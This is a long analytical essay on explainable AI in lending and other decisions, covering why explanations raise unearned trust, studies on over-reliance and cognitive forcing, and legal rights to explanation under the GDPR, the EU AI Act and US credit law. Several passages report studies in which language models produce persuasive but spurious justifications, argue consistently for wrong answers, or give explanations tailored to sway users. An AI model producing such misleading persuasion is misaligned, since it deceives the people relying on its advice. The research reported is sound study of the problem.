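The desire to save effort is a better explanation for why people follow advice than for why explanations raise trust. Someone who only wanted to save effort would do best with no explanation, because a recommendation alone takes less time to read. Saving effort can account for the added trust only when people would otherwise have checked the case and treat reading the explanation as a substitute for checking.

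### Preferring not to know

The causes so far depend on people reading the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let people choose whether to read it. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided how it should allocate real $10,000 loans to two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as high risk. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others could earn $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), called for 2,500 participants.

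In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. They avoided the explanation most when they knew it might involve race and gender.

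In a control condition, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, and this gap almost disappeared. Laziness is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. People with money at stake apparently avoided learning that the profitable choice might be discriminatory.

Participants had reason to expect that the explanation would make their choice harder. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. This relative increase of 40.6% implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Supporters of explanations hope for this effect, but roughly three-quarters of the people who saw the explanation still didn't make that change.

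Other participants could reduce the earnings of people who had followed a biased recommendation for a bonus, and took away 13.3% on average. They did not accept ignorance as an excuse, and penalized people 51% more if they had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a role.

In a second experiment, Chan removed the moral conflict and found that people also undervalue explanations by mistake. Suppose an AI rates a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in her employment, and you then learn that she spent those years earning a professional certificate. An explanation is now worth more to you, because if it shows that the gap led to the rating, you can disregard the rating. Yet after learning such information, participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher walked them through this reasoning.

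Avoidance can't explain the bar-exam result, because those participants were shown the extra material whether or not they wanted it. Avoidance keeps trust from falling when it should, more than it raises trust. It also suggests that laboratory studies, which usually put the explanation on the screen, overestimate how many loan officers would see one.

### Reasons chosen to suit the reader

The law students who judged a bail model were most willing to deploy it when its explanation listed the inputs they had asked for in an earlier survey. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tailored explanations to individuals. They inferred the criteria each of 167 participants used in three decision tasks, then varied how closely the AI's explanations matched those criteria. An explanation that matched them could be plausible without being accurate.

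In two of the tasks, one with objective answers and one about taste, people agreed with the AI more often when the explanations matched their criteria more closely. In the third, high-stakes task, closer matching mainly improved people's ratings and did not improve their decisions. Matching also reduced the differences in how easily the AI swayed participants, so a person's usual scepticism may protect them less against a tailored explanation. Participants found inaccurate tailored explanations much less acceptable in the high-stakes task than in the taste task, and generally expected companies to disclose them.

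An explanation can raise unearned trust without matching people's criteria, since the nutrition app's placebic explanations did not appeal to anybody's criteria. The high-stakes result resembles the one at the copying machine, where an empty reason stopped working once the favour became bigger. People may be harder to sway when more depends on their decision. If so, low-stakes experiments exaggerate how much explanations change important decisions. Explanations may still raise ratings when the stakes are high, as they did in Yang and colleagues' task.

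### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can operate at once, and the results of most experiments fit more than one. A person who saw the bar-exam charts might have felt that she understood the model, admired the charts or been too overwhelmed to object. But the causes lead to different predictions, and they don't all apply to both groups of people.

| Cause | Whom it mainly affects | Prediction that would set it apart |
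|---|---|---|
| Form of a reason | Both groups, when little is at stake | Empty reasons work as well as informative ones until the stakes rise |
| Illusion of understanding | Both groups | Trust falls after people try to predict the system's next decisions |
| Halo effect | Both groups, but especially advised users | A better explanation makes people overestimate the model's accuracy even after they have seen its record |
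| Sign of respect | Decision subjects | The same reason works better from a person than from software, and matters less once people know how others fared |
| Saving effort | Advised users | Explanations stop raising acceptance if people have to check the case first |
| Preferring not to know | Advised users who profit from the decision | People avoid explanations mainly when these might reveal something shameful |
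| Matched criteria | Advised users in the experiment, but possibly decision subjects too | An explanation persuades people who share its criteria more than people who don't |

Some of these reasons overlap. A woman who got a loan from a biased lender might also prefer not to learn why she got it, and a lender could tailor its refusal letters to what each applicant thinks is fair. A refused applicant can save effort too, by accepting the lender's reason instead of appealing.

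Researchers could test two of the causes together, the illusion of understanding and respect, by sending people the same refusal letter signed by either an official or a computer system. Half the recipients would predict how the lender would treat three other applicants before rating their trust. If the prediction task lowered trust equally for both senders, that would suggest the illusion of understanding was a cause. Higher trust in the official's letter, with or without the task, would suggest that respect was.

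Such tests need to measure both attitudes and behaviour, because an explanation may affect them differently. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants gave their own answers, then saw those of an AI that was right half the time. Half also read an explanation that ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven of these 40 ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw no explanation. Yet those who read explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2.

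Neither difference was significant, and only 31 people answered the trust questions. But in the experiment on health claims, people's stated trust in the AI was also only weakly related to how much they changed their minds. Feeling respected could well lead people to speak better of a system without changing how they act, while saving effort could change only how they act.

### When it makes sense to trust a system that gives reasons

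A defender of explanations can reply that the extra trust is often a sensible inference. If good systems usually give better explanations than bad ones, a clear explanation is evidence that the system is good, even for someone who can't check it. People choose doctors and mechanics partly by how well they explain things.

Suppose half of all lenders are fair, and 80% of the fair lenders give clear and specific reasons, but only 40% of the unfair ones do. An applicant who receives a clear reason can then work out the chance that her lender is fair:

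(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

Her trust should rise from 50% to 67%, entirely because fair lenders give clear reasons 80% of the time and unfair lenders only 40%. If unfair lenders gave clear reasons just as often, her trust should stay at 50%.

That difference disappears when good explanations become cheap. An unfair lender once had to pay someone to write a convincing letter for each applicant, but a language model can now do it almost for free. Veldanda's experiment showed that models can justify both refusing and approving the same person. Truong and colleagues warn that people may accept such compelling but spurious explanations and then ask for fewer real ones. A legal duty to give reasons also weakens the inference. If every lender has to send an explanation, an applicant can learn only from its contents, not from receiving it.

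The inference also requires readers who can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The electrocardiogram readers could do this only imperfectly, even in a field they knew. The quality of the explanation must also depend on the quality of the advice. *Fool Me Once?* found that explanations were useful when they were right where the AI was right and wrong where it was wrong, and harmful otherwise.

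Even where good systems do give better explanations, people can read too much into them. A fair lender still makes mistakes, so a clear letter is weak evidence that a particular refusal was right. Additional material should raise trust further only if a bad system would have been less likely to supply it. The bar-exam charts don't meet this condition, because the researchers could have shown the same charts alongside a fair model.

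## What makes trust and reliance follow the quality of the decision?

Researchers have tried to prevent unearned trust by showing people how an AI's advice turned out, warning them about its mistakes and making them think before they accept it. Many of these measures reduce over-reliance, but a measure can do that just by making people use the AI less, even when it is right. A good remedy has to improve discernment, so that people accept right output more often than wrong output, or trust a good system more than a bad one.

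Many studies don't measure whether trust and reliance follow the quality of the decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures, how often people switch to the AI's answer and how far they move towards it. Neither shows whether the AI was right in those cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 68% of right recommendations and 56% of wrong ones with one display of the AI's advice, and 77% and 65% with another. The second display made people follow the AI more, but the gap between right and wrong recommendations was about 12 points with both.

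### Learning from results

People can judge whether an AI deserves trust by seeing how its advice turns out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. Some also saw which inputs most influenced the prediction, and some learned after each case what the couple had done.

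In the 2021 version of the paper, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, feedback made people move further towards the AI's predictions, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had at most half that effect, and their effect was significant in only one of four comparisons. Explanations did not improve people's accuracy. Feedback improved it a little in the first experiment but not significantly in the second.

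It is less clear that feedback helped people tell good AI advice from bad. Among people who saw no explanations, revising an estimate brought them closer to the truth in 57% of cases, with or without feedback, and took them further from it in 21% of cases without feedback and 23% with it. Both the gains and the losses were larger with feedback, so people seem mostly to have followed the AI further whether it was right or wrong. This helped because the AI was more accurate than they were on average.

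People who got feedback also relied on the AI less right after it had misled them, and their errors tended to grow afterwards. A wrong prediction about one couple is weak evidence that the next will be wrong.

Feedback is more useful for telling a good system from a bad one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a language model generated arguments for the right answer to four questions or for the wrong answer to all four. When participants learned the right answers, the good assistant persuaded them more often than the bad one on later questions. Without that feedback, the good assistant persuaded them 90% of the time and the bad one 89%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also gave no feedback in an experiment where an AI advised people on whether someone was over 21. Participants as a whole showed no sign of learning over time.

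People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback, but they may do it by checking whether the adviser agrees with them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which people seemed to do this, valuing advisers who were confident about things the participants already believed. Judging advisers this way would protect poorly against discrimination, because a loan officer who shares a model's bias would consider the model a good adviser.

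### Why injustice produces so little feedback

The speed-dating participants could learn the result for every couple. A lender learns only whether the people it accepted repay their loans. In this invented example, equal numbers of men and women would repay, but the model approves twice as many men:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 80 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
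| Approved and repaid | 54 | 29 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 26 | 51 |

The lender never sees the last row. It sees that 83 of its 90 loans (92%) were repaid, so it has good reason to think the model works. The only hint of a problem is that approved women repaid more often than approved men (97% against 90%). This could mean that the model applied a stricter standard to women, but it could have other causes. The lender could approve a random sample of the people the model refuses. It would find that about 70% of them repay, but it would have to accept some losses. Courts have the same problem with bail, since nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have reoffended if released.

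Even complete results would not expose every unjust decision. The racial rule in the bar-exam experiment was right about 93.7% of candidates, so participants who learned each candidate's result would mostly have seen correct predictions and might have trusted the rule even more. They would have had to sort the results by race and gender to notice that nearly everyone who passed despite a prediction of failure was a Black man.

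### Making people think first

When people get no feedback, they have to judge each recommendation on its merits. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment to make someone think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and pause before settling on a diagnosis.

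In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary and forcing designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, before seeing the suggestion, they had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

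| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all meals | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 64% | 48% |
| Right suggestions accepted (estimate) | 72% | 67% |
| Discernment (estimate) | 8 points | 19 points |

The estimates follow from the other figures. If x is the share of right suggestions that people accepted in the ordinary designs, then

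0.75 × x + 0.25 × 8% = 56%, so x = 72%

The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs. Both are approximate, because the published averages are statistically adjusted.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance without improving overall performance. Their estimates are more encouraging than that conclusion, because discernment roughly doubled. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss in accuracy when it was right cancelled most of a large gain when it was wrong. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still chose the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

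### Warnings, highlighting and hints

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested gentler measures on 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time. One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw coloured highlighting on words the model generated with low confidence. A fourth saw an argument that implied an answer but left them to work it out.

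These are the results for cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer:

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Discernment | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

Highlighting and implied answers made people less likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, measured by Bo and colleagues as a ratio (p = 0.04). It did not in a second task, where people estimated the number of beans in a jar. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it, discernment on that task was 19 points with plain advice, 21 with the disclaimer, 22 with highlighting and zero with implied answers. People given implied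 answers had to finish the calculation themselves, and many may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

Bo and colleagues conclude that the measures reduce over-reliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. The experiment is too small to confirm either the failures or the one success, which was the disclaimer. On the logic questions, each group had only about 60 cases in which correct advice contradicted a participant's first answer, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of 15 points. The disclaimer's success was one of 12 similar comparisons, and chance alone will often produce one significant result in that many.

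Answering before seeing the advice may help, but it doesn't always stop people from following bad advice. Everyone in this experiment answered first, yet people who saw plain advice still switched to wrong answers more than half the time. In the dermatology experiments, answering first made no measurable difference to final accuracy.

Other measures have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis report that measures such as cognitive forcing and second opinions improved appropriate reliance, while several others had no effect or a negative effect. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing how confident the AI was in each case helped people follow correct output and reject wrong output. People shown visual explanations struggled to reject wrong output. Questions from the AI meant to make people reflect improved their accuracy but made their reliance less appropriate.

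Confidence scores have an advantage over delays and disclaimers because they vary from case to case. If an AI is less confident when it is wrong, people can use its score to judge which advice to doubt. A delay is the same for good and bad advice, so it can only give people time to use what they already know. Arguments for and against an answer may help somewhat in both ways. But a confidence score offers little protection against discrimination, because a model that has learned to rate women lower may be completely confident in those ratings.

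### Fairness information in the parole study

People might judge biased advice better if they knew about the bias. In the loan experiment with women's colleges, disclosing the bias made people more critical of the model but did not make their decisions measurably fairer. In their parole study, Daish and colleagues showed a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias next to each recommendation.

The 48 participants' decisions improved on several measures. The racial gap in accuracy narrowed. The accuracy gap between men and women also fell, from 24.5 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17.2 with AI advice and 11.0 with advice and the chart. The share of parole refusals that were right, meaning the candidate went on to reoffend, rose from 45% to 53% and then 63%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions.

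However, the simulated charts came from a random number generator, and half the recommendations were wrong whether the chart showed high or low bias. No participant could have used a chart to tell which recommendations to reject, so the study could not show whether real fairness information would help people do this.

The published averages confirm that discernment did not change. Let a be the share of right recommendations that participants accepted and b the share of wrong ones. Half the recommendations were right, so

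agreement = (a + b)/2 and accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

Without the chart, agreement was 58.9% and accuracy was 59.4%, which implies that participants agreed with 68% of the AI's right recommendations and 49% of its wrong ones. With the chart, the figures were 66% and 47%. Discernment was therefore 19 points without the chart and 20 with it. Someone who ignored the AI and judged 60% of cases correctly would also score 20, because they would agree with 60% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones.

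The chart may not have made decisions fairer. Participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as alone, so the narrower gender and racial gaps could both be due to chance. The improvement in refusals is also doubtful. Half the candidates reoffended, so a group that judges 60% of cases correctly must be right in more than half of its refusals overall, yet the reported average for people deciding alone is 45%. The average could be this low if the researchers gave a score of zero to participants who refused nobody, who would be most common in the shortest series.

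### Why a high satisfaction score is weak evidence

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than counting their mistakes. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether their answers are reliable. Participants judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Sixty-five people tried two kinds of explanation. One showed pictures of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

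| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Found this AI more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Discernment | 41 points | 29 points |

People preferred the ingredient list, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results. In a separate experiment, participants had to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the meal themselves, and most preferred the similar meals. A company that tested explanations this way could pick a different one than if it had tested them on the real task.

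Higher ratings sometimes accompany better decisions. In the same study, people who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw none, and were more accurate (74% against 68%). A low rating can be informative too, because people may ignore an explanation they find unreadable.

A high rating is strong evidence only if bad explanations, or explanations of bad decisions, rarely get one. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people found one-sided explanations helpful for 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, learning that someone found such an explanation helpful raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to just 50.6%:

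0.84 / (0.84 + 0.82) = 50.6%

Part of the problem is the survey questions. In their loan study, Schoeffer and colleagues asked people whether they had received enough information to judge if the procedures were "fair or unfair". A woman who reads that a lender deducts points from women should strongly agree that she had. Her answer would raise the lender's score for informational fairness, even though she had learned that it discriminates.

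Confidence is also a poor guide to whether people rely on advice correctly. On the logic questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice. Participants also rated plain advice as the most helpful, although on those questions they were worst at telling good advice from bad when they received it in that form.

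### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether explanations help people recognise injustice, researchers need a fair and an unfair system, each with and without an explanation. These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show an explanation that raises trust equally in both systems:

| Invented trust ratings | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
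| Fair system | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Unfair system | 3.8 | 4.6 | +0.8 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the second invented example, the explanation widens the gap:

| Invented trust ratings | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair system | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Unfair system | 3.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 1.9 | +1.7 |

Averaging trust over the two systems would make the worse explanation look better. The first explanation would seem successful because it raises average trust by 0.8, while the second would seem useless because it leaves average trust almost unchanged.

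The bar-exam experiment could be extended by showing half the participants the racial rule and the other half a model that predicts from grades and test scores. Ideally, the two would be similarly accurate, so that participants couldn't tell them apart by their success rates. The researchers wouldn't tell participants beforehand that one of the models was biased. They would set the fairness standard in advance and record how much participants trusted the model and whether they would use it or challenge its decisions. A similar experiment with decision subjects would also need to assign good and bad outcomes at random, because people tend to think better of a system that gives them what they want.

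Such an experiment has to be large because it compares two differences. Suppose an explanation changes the gap in trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and each person sees only one of the four versions. Researchers would need about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, four times as many as for a difference of the same size between two groups. The only experiment so far with all four combinations had 25 students. Each student judged all four, which reduces the number of people needed, but 25 is still far too few.

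### What a careful user or organisation can do

A loan officer or doctor can write down a judgment before looking at the AI's. Even if this doesn't improve the decision, it leaves a record of their disagreements, which the organisation can later compare with the results to see which judgment was right. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a doctor already agreed with the AI or changed their judgment to match it.

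They can then check the claims in an explanation instead of judging how well it reads. If the explanation is that an applicant has missed three payments, the officer can look up the payments and ask whether they would justify refusing anyone else. Kim and colleagues' experiment with general knowledge questions suggested that sources make this easier. People also need a reason to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which over-reliance fell when checking became more worthwhile, so an employer who pays staff only for the number of cases they close shouldn't expect them to check much.

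Checking a single case, however carefully, doesn't show how a model treats a group. An organisation should therefore ask the supplier for error rates by group, especially how often the model rejects people who would have repaid. It should also ask how the supplier measured this, since rejected applicants never had a loan to repay. An overall accuracy figure can't replace these rates, as the bar-exam model shows.

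An organisation can test its explanations by planting bad decisions for staff to find. Testing is necessary because the effects of an explanation are hard to guess. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. A bank could mix 20 unjustified refusals and 20 sound ones into a training exercise, and give explanations to half its staff. Suppose staff without explanations overturn 8 of the unjustified refusals and 3 of the sound ones. If staff with explanations overturn 14 and 3, the explanations are helping them find the bad decisions. If they overturn 14 and 9, the explanations have only made them more suspicious of all refusals.

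## Does a right to an explanation help people contest an unjust decision?

If a bank is unwilling to look for its own bad decisions, the people it refuses have to find them. An explanation can make a refusal easier for them to accept, or it can give them grounds to challenge it. These purposes rarely conflict when the refusal is just. For example, an applicant who learns that she was refused for missing three payments can stop suspecting that the bank discriminated against her over her surname. But if the refusal is unjust, an explanation that persuades her to accept it has failed to give her grounds to challenge it.

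### Explanations as evidence

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) argues for the second purpose. It opens with the example of Joseph, a Californian with an excellent credit score of 820. Bank of America refused him a credit card, partly because of a second score from the company SageStream. Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated the score but got no satisfactory answer. In Leben's view, Joseph needed evidence of whether the refusal was fair.

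The paper's abstract refers to evidence that a decision was unfair, while its main thesis refers to evidence that it was fair. This difference matters little as long as the evidence could have supported either conclusion. If a lender would send the same explanation no matter how it made the decision, the explanation is not evidence that the decision was fair or unfair.

Leben starts from the idea that it is fair to treat people differently only because of things they could plausibly control. An insurer may charge smokers more, for example, but a lender may not mark people down for their parents' education. Two kinds of counterfactual are then useful to a refused applicant:

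- Positive evidence of fairness names a change within her control that would have got her the loan. Paying off $2,000 of debt is better evidence than paying off $5,000 and changing careers.
- Negative evidence of fairness shows that changing something irrelevant, such as her gender, would not have got her the loan.

A woman who is refused a loan needs to know both what change would have got her the loan and whether a man with the same debts would have got it. Suppose a lender approves men with debts below $10,000 and women with debts below $8,000, and it refuses a woman who owes $9,000. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had owed $7,900, which sounds fair and even helpful. She can detect the discrimination only if she also learns that a man with her debts would have got the loan.

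The second test is harder to apply when a lender uses a proxy for gender, such as attendance at a women's college. Changing only the applicant's gender would leave the decision the same, so the lender would pass. Leben discusses a related objection, that nobody can change a person's race and hold everything else constant. He replies that the test should vary the features that most closely predict race. Doing the same for gender could reveal the proxy, but only if the lender includes college attendance in the test.

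Leben also denies that companies owe people advice on how to succeed next time. He argues that a company must justify blocking someone's access to credit, but owes that person no further help if the refusal was fair. An applicant can't undo her late payments of the past six months, but learning that they were decisive may show that the lender treated her fairly. Telling her how to qualify next year does not show that this year's decision was fair.

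The weakest point in Leben's account is its standard of fairness. In the 2019 figures he cites, median family wealth in the United States was about $24,000 for Black families and $188,000 for White families. A lender that judged everyone by wealth could pass both of his tests and still refuse far more Black applicants. He recognises this conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups but does not resolve it.

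### Justifying the system instead of the single decision

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) also argue that transparency is valuable because it lets people assess whether decisions are justified, but they doubt that explanations of single decisions can do this. A counterfactual shows an applicant which features mattered in her case, but it presupposes that a lender should judge people by them. People can detect discrimination against a group through ZIP codes, or errors that fall unequally on different groups, only by looking at many decisions.

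They want organisations to publish an algorithm's goal, how the designers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the algorithm achieves it. This is a purpose explanation with two additions. The online shop that told blocked customers it was protecting their "financial well-being" gave only the goal, not how its algorithm measured well-being or how often it blocked people who could pay.

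The shop's sentence also fails Leben's tests, since it gives no circumstances in which the purchase would have gone through. A shop that blocked women more readily than men could have sent the same sentence. Yet Tomaino and colleagues found that purpose explanations like this satisfied people, which casts some doubt on Leben's admittedly speculative claim that people value explanations as evidence. The finding doesn't refute his claim about what people *should* want. If people are content with less, the law has more reason to require explanations that provide evidence.

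Loi and colleagues argue that if an algorithm pursues a justifiable goal well enough and treats everyone consistently, all its decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions. Every system makes some mistakes, so it would be unreasonable to call a lender unjust for making some. But a woman who was refused a loan she would have repaid still wants the lender to correct its mistake about her. She can't learn from published error rates whether the lender has her payment record right, so she also needs an explanation of her own case.

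### What the law requires

| Rule | What the person can ask for | Would a vague statement of purpose be enough? | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision | No | Human intervention and a right to contest most fully automated decisions |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | The AI's role and "the main elements of the decision" | Probably not | None in the article itself |
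| US credit law | "Specific reasons" for a refusal | No | No right to make the lender reconsider, but the applicant can complain to a regulator or sue for discrimination |

The leading case on the GDPR concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough information. The agency then told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce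 the ruling.

The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the bloc's highest court, which ruled in February 2025. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because she couldn't understand it. If the company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

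The explanation must also enable her to challenge the decision, so the Court clearly had the second purpose in mind. The Finnish credit applicant was told that the company had used a rating based on statistical methods, and a reply like that would fail this standard. The Court added that it could be appropriate to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If those data include the person's sex, this could supply the negative evidence that Leben wants. But the press release doesn't specify which variations a company has to include, and a company left to choose could cover only income and debts.

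An expert in the Austrian proceedings proposed that CK should also receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This would address a basic weakness of individual explanations, which don't show applicants how the company treated anyone else. The list would include other people's data, so under the Court's ruling a regulator or judge would have to decide whether she could see it.

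These GDPR rights apply only to fully automated decisions. The Court interpreted this broadly in an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023). A credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The rule may not cover a decision by a loan officer who weighs the score against other evidence.

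Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of those cases, because it applies whenever an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations", but only where other EU law doesn't already give them that right (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A lender that states only what its system is for has hardly described the main elements of a refusal, but courts will have to decide how much detail is enough.

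It is less clear when people can use this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which a July 2026 amendment left unchanged. But the amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, so that they apply only from 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a company could argue that nobody can invoke it before then. The Act will also exempt systems already in use on that date unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

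American lenders have had to give specific reasons for much longer. Under the long-standing text of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they cannot just cite internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score. Leben notes that credit companies have traditionally listed the factors that mattered and left consumers to work out what would have changed the result. Consumers could do that with a simple score in which payment history counted for 35% and amounts owed for 30%. With a complex model, the effect of reducing a debt may depend on everything else in the file, so applicants can no longer tell from a list of factors what a change would have achieved. A reason can also be specific but false, as Massachusetts alleged of Earnest's drop-down menu.

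### Why an appeal makes a process seem fairer

The GDPR combines explanations with human involvement and a right to contest. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested how each of these affects people's opinion of a refusal. In the study, 267 people read about a bank that had refused a fictional applicant a loan for either a house or a holiday.

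Some participants saw how much each input had counted and what would have changed the decision, while others saw only the list of inputs. Some read that a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence. The researchers also varied whether and how Kim could appeal. In one version she couldn't. In another she could object and send more information, which the same system would assess. In the third, a new human reviewer would decide again from the original information.

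Explanations raised perceived informational fairness (partial eta squared = 0.22), and the chance to appeal raised perceived procedural fairness (0.14). Both effects were large. Neither human oversight (p = 0.95) nor the stakes of the decision had a detectable effect on procedural fairness. Procedural fairness (regression coefficient = 0.87) was more closely linked than informational fairness (0.27) to how fair people found the decision process overall. A bank that wants to seem fair might therefore gain more from offering an appeal than from improving its explanations.

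Two further results suggest that people didn't look closely at what an appeal could achieve. Appeals raised perceived procedural fairness about equally with and without an explanation, though it is hard to argue against a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The two kinds of appeal also did equally well, even though one went to a new human and the other went back to the system that had refused the case. However, in an exploratory analysis, participants rated the appeal to a new human as more ethical.

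Having an appeal made the process seem better to participants, but it didn't convince them that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated her voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if she could object to the decision and −0.65 if a new reviewer would decide. They rated her influence over the outcome below −1 in all three versions.

Participants gave opinions about a procedure that was only described to them. Kim never appealed, and the bank never corrected a decision. The researchers left out gender and marital status because these are legally protected characteristics, so participants could not compare an openly discriminatory refusal with a fair one. Participants learned only that an appeals office existed, so one that rejected every complaint might have earned the same ratings.

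The finding on human oversight may also be specific to this design, in which an employee stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure. In later doctoral work, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) found that human intervention did make decisions seem fairer. People's views depended on who the decision-maker was, what kind of model it used and where the data came from. Her interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals showed that people also rely on others to contest a decision, including the officials they deal with and third parties, so even a letter that explains everything may be of little use to someone who has nobody to help them answer it.

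### Do explanations lead the right people to appeal?

To show that explanations help people contest unjust decisions, researchers would have to count appeals, but a rise in appeals would not be enough, because explanations could also encourage people whom a lender had rightly refused. Fewer appeals would not prove that explanations had deterred people with valid complaints, since those who were rightly refused may sensibly give up.

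Suppose a lender refuses 200 people, half of them unjustly, and 20 from each half appeal. If, with better explanations, 50 people appeal unjust refusals and only 10 appeal just ones, the explanations have helped people choose which decisions to contest. If both numbers rise to 40, the explanations have only increased appeals. If both fall to 10, they have discouraged people from appealing without helping them judge which refusals are unjust. The lender's own reversal rate can't show which of these happened, because a reviewer who shares the model's bias will uphold unjust refusals.

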